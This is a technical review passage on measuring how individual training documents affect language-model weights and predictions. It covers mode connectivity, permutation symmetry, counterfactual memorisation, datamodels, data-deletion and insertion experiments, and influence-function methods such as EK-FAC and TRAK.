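$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\big[\,\ell((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta_A) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta_B)\,\big].$$

Speck and Shepard tested 21 values of $\alpha$ on 512 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long. Two unaltered models with different seeds had losses of roughly 3.2 nats each, but blends of them reached about 8.1, so the barrier was about 4.9 nats. The barrier between an altered model and its twin was only about 0.15 nats.

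| Pair of models | Distance between weights | Loss barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Harrington run and its twin | 236.9 | 0.153 |
| Nicol run and its twin | 233.4 | 0.146 |
| Random-character run and its twin | 234.8 | 0.145 |
| Two unaltered runs with different seeds | 532.9 | 4.930 |

The distance between the altered runs and their twins was 44.1 per cent of the distance between runs with different seeds, but the barrier was only 3.0 per cent as high. When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two models linearly mode connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to study when the outcome of training becomes settled. They made two copies of a partly trained image network and finished training them with the data in different orders. A small network's copies ended up linearly connected if it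 had completed 3 per cent of its training before it was copied, while a larger network needed about 20 per cent. Speck and Shepard made their change about 2 per cent of the way through training, but it was a much milder disturbance because all the later batches stayed the same.

They take the small barrier to mean that the passage moved the model within a single basin, or low-lying region of the loss. That seems right, although a barrier of 0.15 nats isn't quite zero. But we can infer little about the fact itself from the barrier, because the text used to measure it mentions neither Harrington nor Nicol. Kwok and colleagues also note that linearly connected networks can still perform differently on individual examples, so two models with no barrier between them could give different answers about who played the piano.

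Before training any of the models, Speck and Shepard registered a comparison between the barriers for the two prose passages. The barriers differed by 0.007 nats ($p = 0.51$), and the smallest difference they could reliably have detected was 0.032 nats. The two passages' effects on the barrier were almost uncorrelated across seeds, so comparing runs with the same seed barely reduced the noise. Speck and Shepard point out that adding another pair of passages would therefore have taken no more compute than adding another seed, and would have taught them more.

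### Why different seeds can't be compared weight by weight

Models with different seeds may do the same job with their parts in a different order. Take a network with two neurons, where $r(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise:

$$y = 3\,r(2x) + 5\,r(-x).$$

Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, with input weights 2 and −1 and output weights 3 and 5. Swapping the neurons makes the input weights −1 and 2 and the output weights 5 and 3. The output is the same for every input $x$, because the sum has the same two terms in the opposite order. But all four weights have changed, and the distance between the two networks is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. Someone who subtracted one network's weights from the other's would find that every weight differs, and might mistake this for a difference in what the networks do.

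Blending the two networks shows where a barrier can come from. Halfway between them, both input weights are 0.5 and both output weights are 4, so the blend computes $8\,r(0.5x)$. Both original networks give 6 at $x = 1$ and 5 at $x = -1$, but the blend gives 4 at $x = 1$ and 0 at $x = -1$.

Researchers call this permutation symmetry. One can reorder any number of neurons in a language model's feed-forward layer without changing the output, provided that the weights going into and out of them are reordered in the same way. The same is true of attention heads. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small GPT-2-style models with eight heads in each layer, so the heads in a layer could be put in any of 40,320 orders without changing the output. One can also rotate the vector that carries information from layer to layer, after slightly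 rewriting the normalisation steps, as long as the surrounding weights are rotated to match.

Speck and Shepard compared the internal signals of two GPT-2 models with different seeds. The typical similarity was about zero when they compared unit by unit, but between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the layer, when they used a measure that ignores rotations. An altered run and its twin, which start from the same weights, were also similar unit by unit, with scores of 0.82 to 0.96. So it makes sense to subtract one model's weights from the other's for twins, but not for models with different seeds.

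One can sometimes undo the reordering. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* that rearrange the units of one network to match another, and removed the barrier between separately trained image networks. Rearrangement alone is not enough for language models. The barrier between two of Theus and colleagues' small models was 4.35 nats before alignment, 1.58 after alignment by reordering alone, and 0.41 when rotations were also allowed. Li and Shen (2026) reduced the barrier between two Pythia models with 160 million parameters from 6.28 to 0.18 in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. A considerably higher barrier remained with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

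These results change how one should read the 3.0 per cent. Speck and Shepard did not align their models, so mismatched units probably account for much of the barrier between seeds. If alignment reduced that barrier as much as it did in the Pythia models, it would fall from 4.9 nats to about 0.14, no more than the barrier between an altered run and its twin. With the smaller reduction that Theus and colleagues achieved, it would fall to about 0.46 nats. The comparison is rough because both groups trained their alignments to lower the loss that the barrier measures, and aligning the twins in the same way might lower their barrier too.

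The fifteenfold gap between 44.1 and 3.0 per cent may be much smaller than Speck and Shepard suggest. They call it a lower bound because alignment would reduce the distance between seeds and so raise the first figure, but it would also raise the second, perhaps by much more. This doesn't affect the finding that three very different passages moved the weights equally far, since that involves no comparison between seeds.

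### What a subtraction might still reveal

One can't find a fact just by subtracting two finished models and looking for the weights that changed most, because the size of the difference doesn't reflect what the passage said. But the difference also has a direction, which can vary even when the size is the same. At the start of training, the direction did depend on the passage. Speck and Shepard compared the directions in which the three passages changed the batch's gradient, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.945 between the Harrington and Nicol passages, and 0.790 between Harrington and the random characters. The shared 830 tokens presumably account for much of this similarity, but the passages still changed the first update in different ways. Speck and Shepard did not test whether the direction still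 depends on the passage at the end of training, another 9,335 steps later.

This experiment could hardly have settled the question anyway, because by the end Speck and Shepard could no longer detect that the models remembered either passage. A weight difference can't show where a fact is stored if the model no longer retains it. A better test would use a fact that the model retains, and several runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. If the weight differences for one fact resembled each other more than they resembled those for other facts, subtracting the weights would have found something specific to that fact. Comparing the weights soon after the models saw the passage would also help. At step 249 the models had measurably learned the passage, and the distance between an altered run and its twin was still less than one per cent of what it later became.

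## Retraining on edited data at reduced scale

Speck and Shepard changed one row of text out of about 2.4 million, and by the end of training they could no longer detect the effect of the change on the model's predictions. Other researchers have made such effects easier to measure by changing more text, averaging over hundreds of models, or testing the model soon after the change. Most have also looked for ways to answer many questions with the same runs.

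### Random subsets of the data

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define an image classifier's memorisation of a training image as the probability that a classifier trained with the image labels it correctly, minus the same probability for one trained without it. Measuring this with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes about $1/\sigma^2$ training runs per image. For 50,000 images and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is five million runs.

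They avoided this by training every network on a random 70 per cent of the images. For any given image, about 70 per cent of the networks have seen it and the rest haven't, so the same networks can serve for every image. With $t$ networks, and $p$ the smaller of the share of images included and the share left out, the expected squared error is at most about

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $t = 4{,}000$, the number of runs used for the smaller datasets, the bound is 0.0012, which corresponds to an error of about 0.035. So 4,000 runs give a better estimate for all 50,000 images than five million runs would have given by testing one image at a time. However, the method measures what an image adds to a random 70 per cent of the data, rather than to all the other images, and an image may matter more in the smaller set because some of its near-copies are missing.

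On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images that depended noticeably on particular training images, and 1,298 of these depended on just one. A single example can therefore have a clear effect if no other example in the data can substitute for it.

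Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. The counterfactual memorisation of a document $x$ is the average performance on $x$ of models trained with it, minus that of models trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the data, $A$ is the training procedure, and $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. The averages are over the subsets and the randomness of training. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition.

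Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. They rejected the simpler design of comparing two models whose training data differ in one document, because the randomness of a single run would outweigh the effect. Rankings of the documents were already similar between separate groups of 96 models.

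Unusual material, such as text in capitals, tables, and pages that mixed languages, scored highest. News reports of specific events often came next, and pages built from a common template scored low. Among about 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, scores tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

This makes the method poorly suited to facts that many documents state, such as the capital of France. Suppose ten documents state a fact. A training set that excludes one of them still includes at least one of the other nine with probability $1 - 0.75^9$, or about 92 per cent, so each document's score will be small even if the model depends entirely on the ten for that fact. Zhang and colleagues intended this because they wanted to filter out common knowledge, and they give "Paris is a city in France" as an example.

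The same two groups of models can also be compared on a different text to measure how a document affects predictions there. The strongest effects were between near-identical texts. One news report raised accuracy on another copy of itself by 0.378, while a report of a turkey recall raised accuracy on another outlet's report of the same recall by only 0.036. The measure seems to have reflected shared wording much more than shared facts, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models would show effects between texts with the same meaning but different words. Each model also read its data 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes, so the scores probably exaggerate the effect of a single document in an ordinary training run.

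### Predicting the result of a run

With enough runs on random subsets, one can try to predict the result of a run that nobody has done. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with a regression. They fix one target, such as a test image, and let $z_j$ be 1 if training example $j$ was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. They then fit

$$g(z) = \theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j z_j$$

to the outputs of many trained models. The coefficient $\theta_j$ estimates how much including example $j$ changes the output for that target. The fit penalises non-zero coefficients, on the assumption that most examples have nothing to do with any one target. The output is the score the classifier gives the right label minus the highest score it gives a wrong one.

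Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so eight GPUs could train them all in about a week. The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average results on new random halves.

The regression also did well at predicting the effects of deliberate deletions, which is harder because a set of images chosen for its effect differs greatly from a random half. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images picked out by the regression made the retrained models wrong. When the researchers gave the chosen images false labels instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

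Nobody seems likely to repeat this with large language models soon. Even at \$4 each, the earlier estimate for one of Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs, 300,000 runs would cost \$1.2 million, and the regression would need a coefficient for every document. Zhang and colleagues considered the method computationally infeasible even for their own much smaller language models. Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the whole class of models that a procedure produces. It doesn't explain why one particular model gives an answer.

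The regression fails for facts that appear in many documents, much as leave-one-out tests do. Almost every random half of the data contains many statements of the fact, so every coefficient comes out near zero. Smaller subsets help if there are only a few copies. With ten copies, a random tenth of the data contains none of them 35 per cent of the time. Ilyas and colleagues also trained on random tenths, which took 1.5 million networks for CIFAR-10 alone.

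### Deleting the documents that answer a question

If the documents that matter are known in advance, two runs may be enough. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA and searched for documents that mention both the main subject of the question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software matched different names for the same person or place.

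They grouped the questions by the number of such documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and took 100 questions from each group. Then they deleted every matching document from C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on all of C4.

The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many matching documents in the original data. The models differed little on questions with few matching documents, because neither could answer them. This is good evidence that the documents taught the model the answers, and supports the correlation between document counts and accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues had found in existing models.

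Matching on two names is imprecise, however. The deletion removed about 30 per cent of C4, but when Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, only 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question. Another 27 per cent had some relevant information, and the remaining 40 per cent had none. The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the effects of shorter training and missing documents can't be separated on those questions. A comparison with untouched questions would have been better. The general loss was slight, so it probably doesn't explain a large drop, but it makes the size of the deletion's effect hard to estimate.

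### Inserting text in known amounts

Researchers who add text to the training data don't have to search for matching documents. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each of the four combinations, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose training data also contained book passages, biographies, test questions and other planted texts. By the formula used earlier, the eight models would cost about \$150,000 to train.

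Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies serve as a control within a single model. If the model reproduces the 16-copy texts better, this is unlikely to be because they were easier. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, less than 0.1% of even the smaller training set.

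"Hubble: a Model Suite to Advance the Study of LLM Memorization" reports that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. For example, a password that appears once is memorised better when the training set is smaller. Six 1-billion-parameter models, trained with text inserted only during different phases of training, also showed that a model can forget text that doesn't appear again.

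The biographies are the most useful material for research on facts. Each gives an invented person nine attributes, including a name, a nationality and a birthday. A researcher can ask the model for a birthday and know how many times the training data stated it. The random assignment lets the researcher estimate the average effect of, say, 16 copies across many biographies, but it provides only a single noisy observation of the effect on one person's birthday.

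### Rerunning one stretch of training

With a fully open model, a researcher can edit a short stretch of the training data and rerun only that part of training. Nadkarni and colleagues reran 500 steps of the smaller OLMo 2 model and 150 steps of the 7-billion-parameter one, all within the first 3,150 steps of training. A 500-step rerun of the smaller model would cost roughly \$20 at the prices given earlier.

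The researchers tested facts such as Puerto Maldonado being in Peru. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model ranked the right answer highest, provided it also did so at every later checkpoint they tested. For facts learned at the end of a stretch of training, they replaced the matching documents in that stretch with unrelated ones from the next stretch. In over 96 per cent of cases, the replacement had the same number of tokens as the original. They ran every condition five times.

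Replacing the documents that named both subject and object changed 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the stretch of training data. Accuracy on the target facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common answer for the relation. Replacing every document that named either the subject or the object meant editing 17.3 to 43.7 per cent of the documents, and the models then failed to learn the target facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. Kandpal and colleagues had no such control.

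The difference between the two edits suggests that documents which name only Puerto Maldonado, or only Peru, help the model learn where the town is. They might link the two through some third thing, such as a river or a region. But a model that has seen no recent mention of a small town may simply handle its name badly, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Training on the same kind of fact about other places doesn't seem to matter much, since replacing the matched documents with ones that stated such facts had much the same effect as replacing them with random documents.

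Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took facts the model would learn in the next stretch of training and moved the matching documents earlier. Accuracy on those facts rose sooner than it otherwise would have, but never reached 100 per cent.

Multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions often don't name a subject and an object, so for these they found documents with two kinds of search software instead. One matched keywords, and the other compared embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. They replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question.

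| Model and test | Rerun on unchanged data | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

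The first column of results shows how much even a short rerun can vary. Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the original run answered correctly at that checkpoint, yet reruns on the same data from the same starting point got only 78 to 90 per cent of them right. They attribute the difference to the way training is spread across GPUs. The model presumably favours the right answer to a newly learned question by only a small margin, so a tiny change in the weights can make it answer wrongly. If Nadkarni and colleagues had compared the edited runs with the original checkpoint, they would have blamed the edits for a drop of up to 22 points that occurs without them.

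The search methods also missed a lot. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the best-matching documents, it rated only 9.8 to 61.3 per cent as containing enough to answer the question, depending on the test and the method. The earlier training text, which they left unchanged, may also have supplied some answers. The design shows what a stretch of text contributed to a fact at one point early in training, but not whether the finished model would have known the fact anyway.

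### Planting invented facts

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, trained models on invented facts, which the models couldn't have learned from earlier text. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training from OLMo checkpoints with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted the passages into the training batches. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

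They tested each passage with 15 incomplete sentences and measured the log probability of the missing words. Five sentences quoted the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several statements from the passage. Speck and Shepard tested only the passage itself.

The log probability usually peaks some steps after the exposure, because the optimizer's running average spreads the effect of a gradient over later updates. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps, by which time only about half a per cent of the gradient's contribution to that average remains. If $\ell_0$ is the log probability before the first exposure, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ the peak after the last, and $\ell_t$ the value $t$ steps after that peak, the share that the model retains is

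$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_t - \ell_0}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_0}.$$

If the log probability rises from −5 to −4 and then falls back to −4.7, the model has kept 30 per cent of the gain.

Each exposure immediately raised the log probability, which then declined until the next exposure. The gain was largest for sentences taken from the passage and smallest for those that combined several statements. With paraphrased exposures, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones. Repeating the same words gave bigger gains but faster forgetting, and the two methods had reached a similar level 2,000 steps into the experiment. The larger model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

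Chang and colleagues describe the forgetting as a power law, fast at first and then slower. This may explain why models are bad at rare facts. If a model loses the whole gain from one mention before the next, the gains never add up. The forgetting also fits the finding in *Hubble* that a fixed number of copies has less effect in a larger training set, where the copies are further apart.

One weakness is that Chang and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier state, not with a twin that never saw the passage. The log probability of an unseen passage can drift during training, and Speck and Shepard found such drift even between twins. Drift can't easily explain a sudden jump just after an exposure, but it could account for part of a slow decline over a thousand steps.

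### Ten experiments in one run

Planted text takes up so little of the training data that one training run can include several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the smaller OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens with ten experiments that together changed 1.8 per cent of the data. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs. At \$2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about \$5,800, or \$580 per experiment. They did the same with three other model sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

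For comparison, they took the public OLMo 2 checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for the same final 10,000 steps as their own model, without the edits. They could do this instead of training a second model from scratch because their model had the same starting weights as the public one and was trained on the same batches, apart from the edits. Accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions outside the experiments was 55.5 per cent for the unedited model and 55.2 for the edited one.

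Bordt and Pawelczyk tested how much text it takes to teach a model a fact. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented passages and had a small language model paraphrase each 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability that the model being trained gave to the right answers. The program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch if this probability was too far below a steadily rising target, and halved the number if it was too far above. Later in training, they capped these adjustments. By the end, the probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 per cent of questions about the passages correctly.

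This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage. Bordt and Pawelczyk present that as a rough estimate of what the model needs to acquire the facts "robustly", though that word seems too strong for 25 per cent accuracy. The paraphrases may also have taught less than natural text would. Still, the token count suggests why a single exposure had so little effect on Speck and Shepard's models.

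In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk took 1,000 sequences that the ordinary model could complete word for word and deleted every exact copy from the training data. A model trained on the edited data could still complete 74.4 per cent of them. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which presumably remained in the data as many near-copies. Deleting exact copies can therefore leave a model able to reproduce most of the deleted text, even when the deletion covers the whole training run.

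Sharing a run only works if the experiments don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk call them independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are present. Testing this directly would take a full training run for every combination, so they devised a cheaper check:

1. Take a checkpoint partway through training.
2. Train it for 100 more steps, with about 1 per cent of the data replaced by the text of one experiment.
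3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one.
4. Repeat this for each experiment, and once with all of them together.

Two experiments interfere if the text for one changes the outcome of the other. To see whether the check could detect interference, the researchers first tried it on benchmarks that probably overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, and the result was similar with OLMo 2 models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

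The check left out the deletion experiment, because 100 training steps without a text have little effect on a model already trained on it many times. It could also miss interference that builds up slowly over a full run. Wei and colleagues used more compute to address the same problem, training three extra models, each with only one of their three kinds of planted text.

Testing many facts in one run requires choosing them carefully. Facts about unrelated people could probably share a run, but the population of Paris and its status as a capital could easily interfere, since both appear in the same documents. A shared run also has only one seed, so the result for a single fact could be quite different with another seed.

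### What these experiments reveal about the weights

Nearly all of these experiments measure what the models output. Bordt and Pawelczyk also compared the overall size of the weights in several layers, and found that it grew in almost the same way with and without the experiments. This suggests that training remained stable, but it doesn't show where a fact is stored, because two sets of weights can have the same overall size and still differ in every position, as (3, 4) and (4, 3) do.

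Feldman and Zhang's study gives rough evidence of where a network memorises images. To save time, they tried retraining only the last layer on each random subset, using earlier layers that had already been trained on all the images. This failed completely to detect memorised images. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference once the earlier layers had been trained on it, so they concluded that most of the memorisation happens in the earlier layers. The finding concerns image labels, and it narrows the location only to a large part of the network.

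*ModelPred* (2021) is a rare attempt to predict the trained weights themselves. It uses a neural network to learn the relation between a training set and the resulting weights. The paper judges its predictions by their straight-line distance from the true weights and suggests that future work also consider differences in behaviour. Speck and Shepard's results support that suggestion.

The designs that use hundreds of models are badly suited to studying weights, since models with different seeds may arrange their parts differently. Subtracting Bordt and Pawelczyk's model from its unedited counterpart would mix the effects of ten experiments. Short reruns look more promising, because the weights have had as few as 150 steps to drift. Researchers could use Nadkarni and colleagues' repeated reruns on unchanged data to measure how much the weights vary without an edit, and they would need to subtract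 that variation before attributing any change to the fact.

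## Estimates from the gradients of the finished model

A short rerun takes little compute, but every new question needs another one. Influence functions need no new runs. They use a finished model's gradients to estimate how its weights would have differed if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. The calculation estimates the change in every weight before estimating the change in behaviour, so it seems able to answer both of our questions at once.

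### The derivation

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, and suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over all $N$ examples,

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

At this minimum the gradient of $J$ is zero. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best weights $\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, so the gradient of that sum must be zero there:

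$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

We don't know $\theta_\epsilon$, but it should be close to $\theta^*$. The gradient of $J$ was zero at $\theta^*$, so at $\theta_\epsilon$ it equals whatever the move has added. The Hessian $H$ supplies that amount, approximately $H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta^*)$. In the second term we can use the old weights, because $\epsilon$ is already small. This gives

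$$H(\theta_\epsilon - \theta^*) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^*) \approx 0,$$

and therefore

$$\theta_\epsilon - \theta^* \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

This is the estimated parameter effect. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it. To get the behavioural effect, multiply the change in each weight by the probe's gradient for that weight, and add up the results:

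$$f(\theta_\epsilon) - f(\theta^*) \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number, the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameter moves. The loss is like a valley with the parameter resting at the bottom. Extra weight on one example pushes the parameter sideways until the slope balances the push. This happens sooner in a steep-sided valley than in a flat one, so dividing the push by the curvature gives the distance the parameter moves.

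With several parameters, the Hessian also describes how they interact. Suppose

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The example's gradient is nonzero only for the first weight, but the estimated change is $(2\epsilon, -\epsilon)$. The second weight falls because, once the first has risen, a lower second weight fits the other data better. So we can't tell from a text's gradient alone which weights the text changes.

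### A worked example

Take the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 as the training data, and let the model be a single parameter $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ on each number $x$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, which is 5. There the gradient for the number 8 is $5 - 8 = -3$, and the Hessian is 1. Removing 8 means setting $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the estimated change is

$$-\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) \times 1^{-1} \times (-3) = -0.75.$$

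The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so the true change is −1. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature from all four numbers when only three remain. Those three contribute three quarters of the curvature, and dividing −0.75 by 0.75 gives −1. If the probe is $\theta^2$, its gradient at 5 is 10, so the estimated behavioural effect is $10 \times (-0.75) = -7.5$. The true effect is $16 - 25 = -9$.

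The gap shrinks as the data grow, but only if the deleted share is small. With 400 numbers, a hundred of each, removing one 8 changes the mean by −0.00752, and the estimate is −0.00750. But removing all hundred 8s lowers the mean to 4 again, a change of −1, while the hundred estimates add up to only −0.75.

Adding up separate scores can therefore miss a fact that many documents state. Small gradients make this worse, because once a model predicts "Paris" almost perfectly, the gradients from those documents are close to zero, and even a thousand scores can add up to very little.

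### Scaling up

Neural networks break two assumptions in the derivation. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The loss can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and the formula no longer makes sense. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ treats the model's output as a linear function of the weights near their current values, which rules out negative curvature for the usual training losses. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the calculation multiplies the gradient along a direction of curvature 0.001 by about 10, rather than by 1,000.

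The matrix is also too large to write out. For GPT-2's 124 million parameters, it would have $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that avoids writing it out, but the method can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and must be rerun for every probe.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a much faster way. They borrowed an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which other researchers had developed to speed up training. It simplifies the matrix in three steps:

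1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring any curvature between weights in different layers.
2. Within a layer, replace the curvature matrix with a product of two much smaller ones. The gradient for a weight is the signal coming into it multiplied by the error signal at its output, so one small matrix can describe the incoming signals and the other the error signals.
3. Keep the directions that this product picks out, but measure the curvature along each of them afresh, using sampled gradients.

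A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has four million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers instead. It has to be fitted only once per model, and each new probe after that takes little compute.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work was an image model with 300 million. They included only the feed-forward weights, partly because these make up most of the model and partly because earlier research had linked them to factual knowledge.

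The gradients of the training texts now take the most computation. Computing them for every text takes about as much as training the model, though one such pass scores every document. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was a keyword search that picked 10,000 candidates for each prompt, but this misses texts that are related in meaning and share few words. The other was to score at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long, against many prompts at once. They compressed the prompts' gradients to fit them in memory, with little loss of accuracy.

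For all four model sizes, the 100 highest-scoring sequences for simple factual prompts, such as "Inflation is often measured using", often contained the information needed to complete the sentence. Multiplying the two gradients together without the curvature correction gave top sequences with no noticeable connection to the prompt. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to steer a model's internal signals, suggests that the correction helps because it favours influence specific to one concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

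A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight prompts in the largest model. No sequence scored as high as 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many texts. But the influence was uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the prompt.

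### Random projections

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, deal with the size of the matrix by shrinking the gradients before they use them. For a classifier, the method has five steps:

1. Approximate the model's output near its final weights by a linear function of the weights. The gradients then play the part that input data play in an ordinary regression.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to a much shorter list. Such a projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the later steps need little else.
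3. Score each training example with a standard formula for how a regression changes when one example is left out.
4. Repeat this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, and combine the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest, on the assumption that most examples have nothing to do with any one output.

If $\phi(z)$ is the shortened gradient for the output of interest and the rows of $\Phi$ are those of the training examples, the scores from one model are

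$$\phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q.$$

The matrix $Q$ holds one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for each training example, so examples that the model already predicts well count for little. Park and colleagues note that one can derive the same formula as an influence function with the Gauss–Newton matrix. In practice, the method differs from EK-FAC mainly in how it makes the inversion tractable.

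Averaging over models also changes what is being estimated. EK-FAC estimates refer to one finished model, while TRAK's refer to a typical model from the same training procedure. Park and colleagues chose this deliberately, since the data can't explain differences between seeds. Averaging requires several training runs, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Ilyas and colleagues used for their regression.

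TRAK is a poor tool for finding where a fact is stored. Each number in a shortened gradient is a random mixture of contributions from every weight, so the scores can't be traced back to particular layers. Averaging over models with different seeds would make this even harder, because their weights don't correspond.

### What newer versions change

More computation can't make EK-FAC more accurate, because its simplifying assumptions remain. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit with a method called ASTRA. The calculation needs a vector $x$ for which $(G + \lambda I)x$ equals the probe's gradient. ASTRA takes the EK-FAC answer as its first guess for $x$. At each step, it multiplies the current guess by $G + \lambda I$, using a batch of training data, and compares the product with the gradient. It then uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction. Hundreds of these corrections bring the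 guess closer to the exact answer, while the older iterative method could need thousands.

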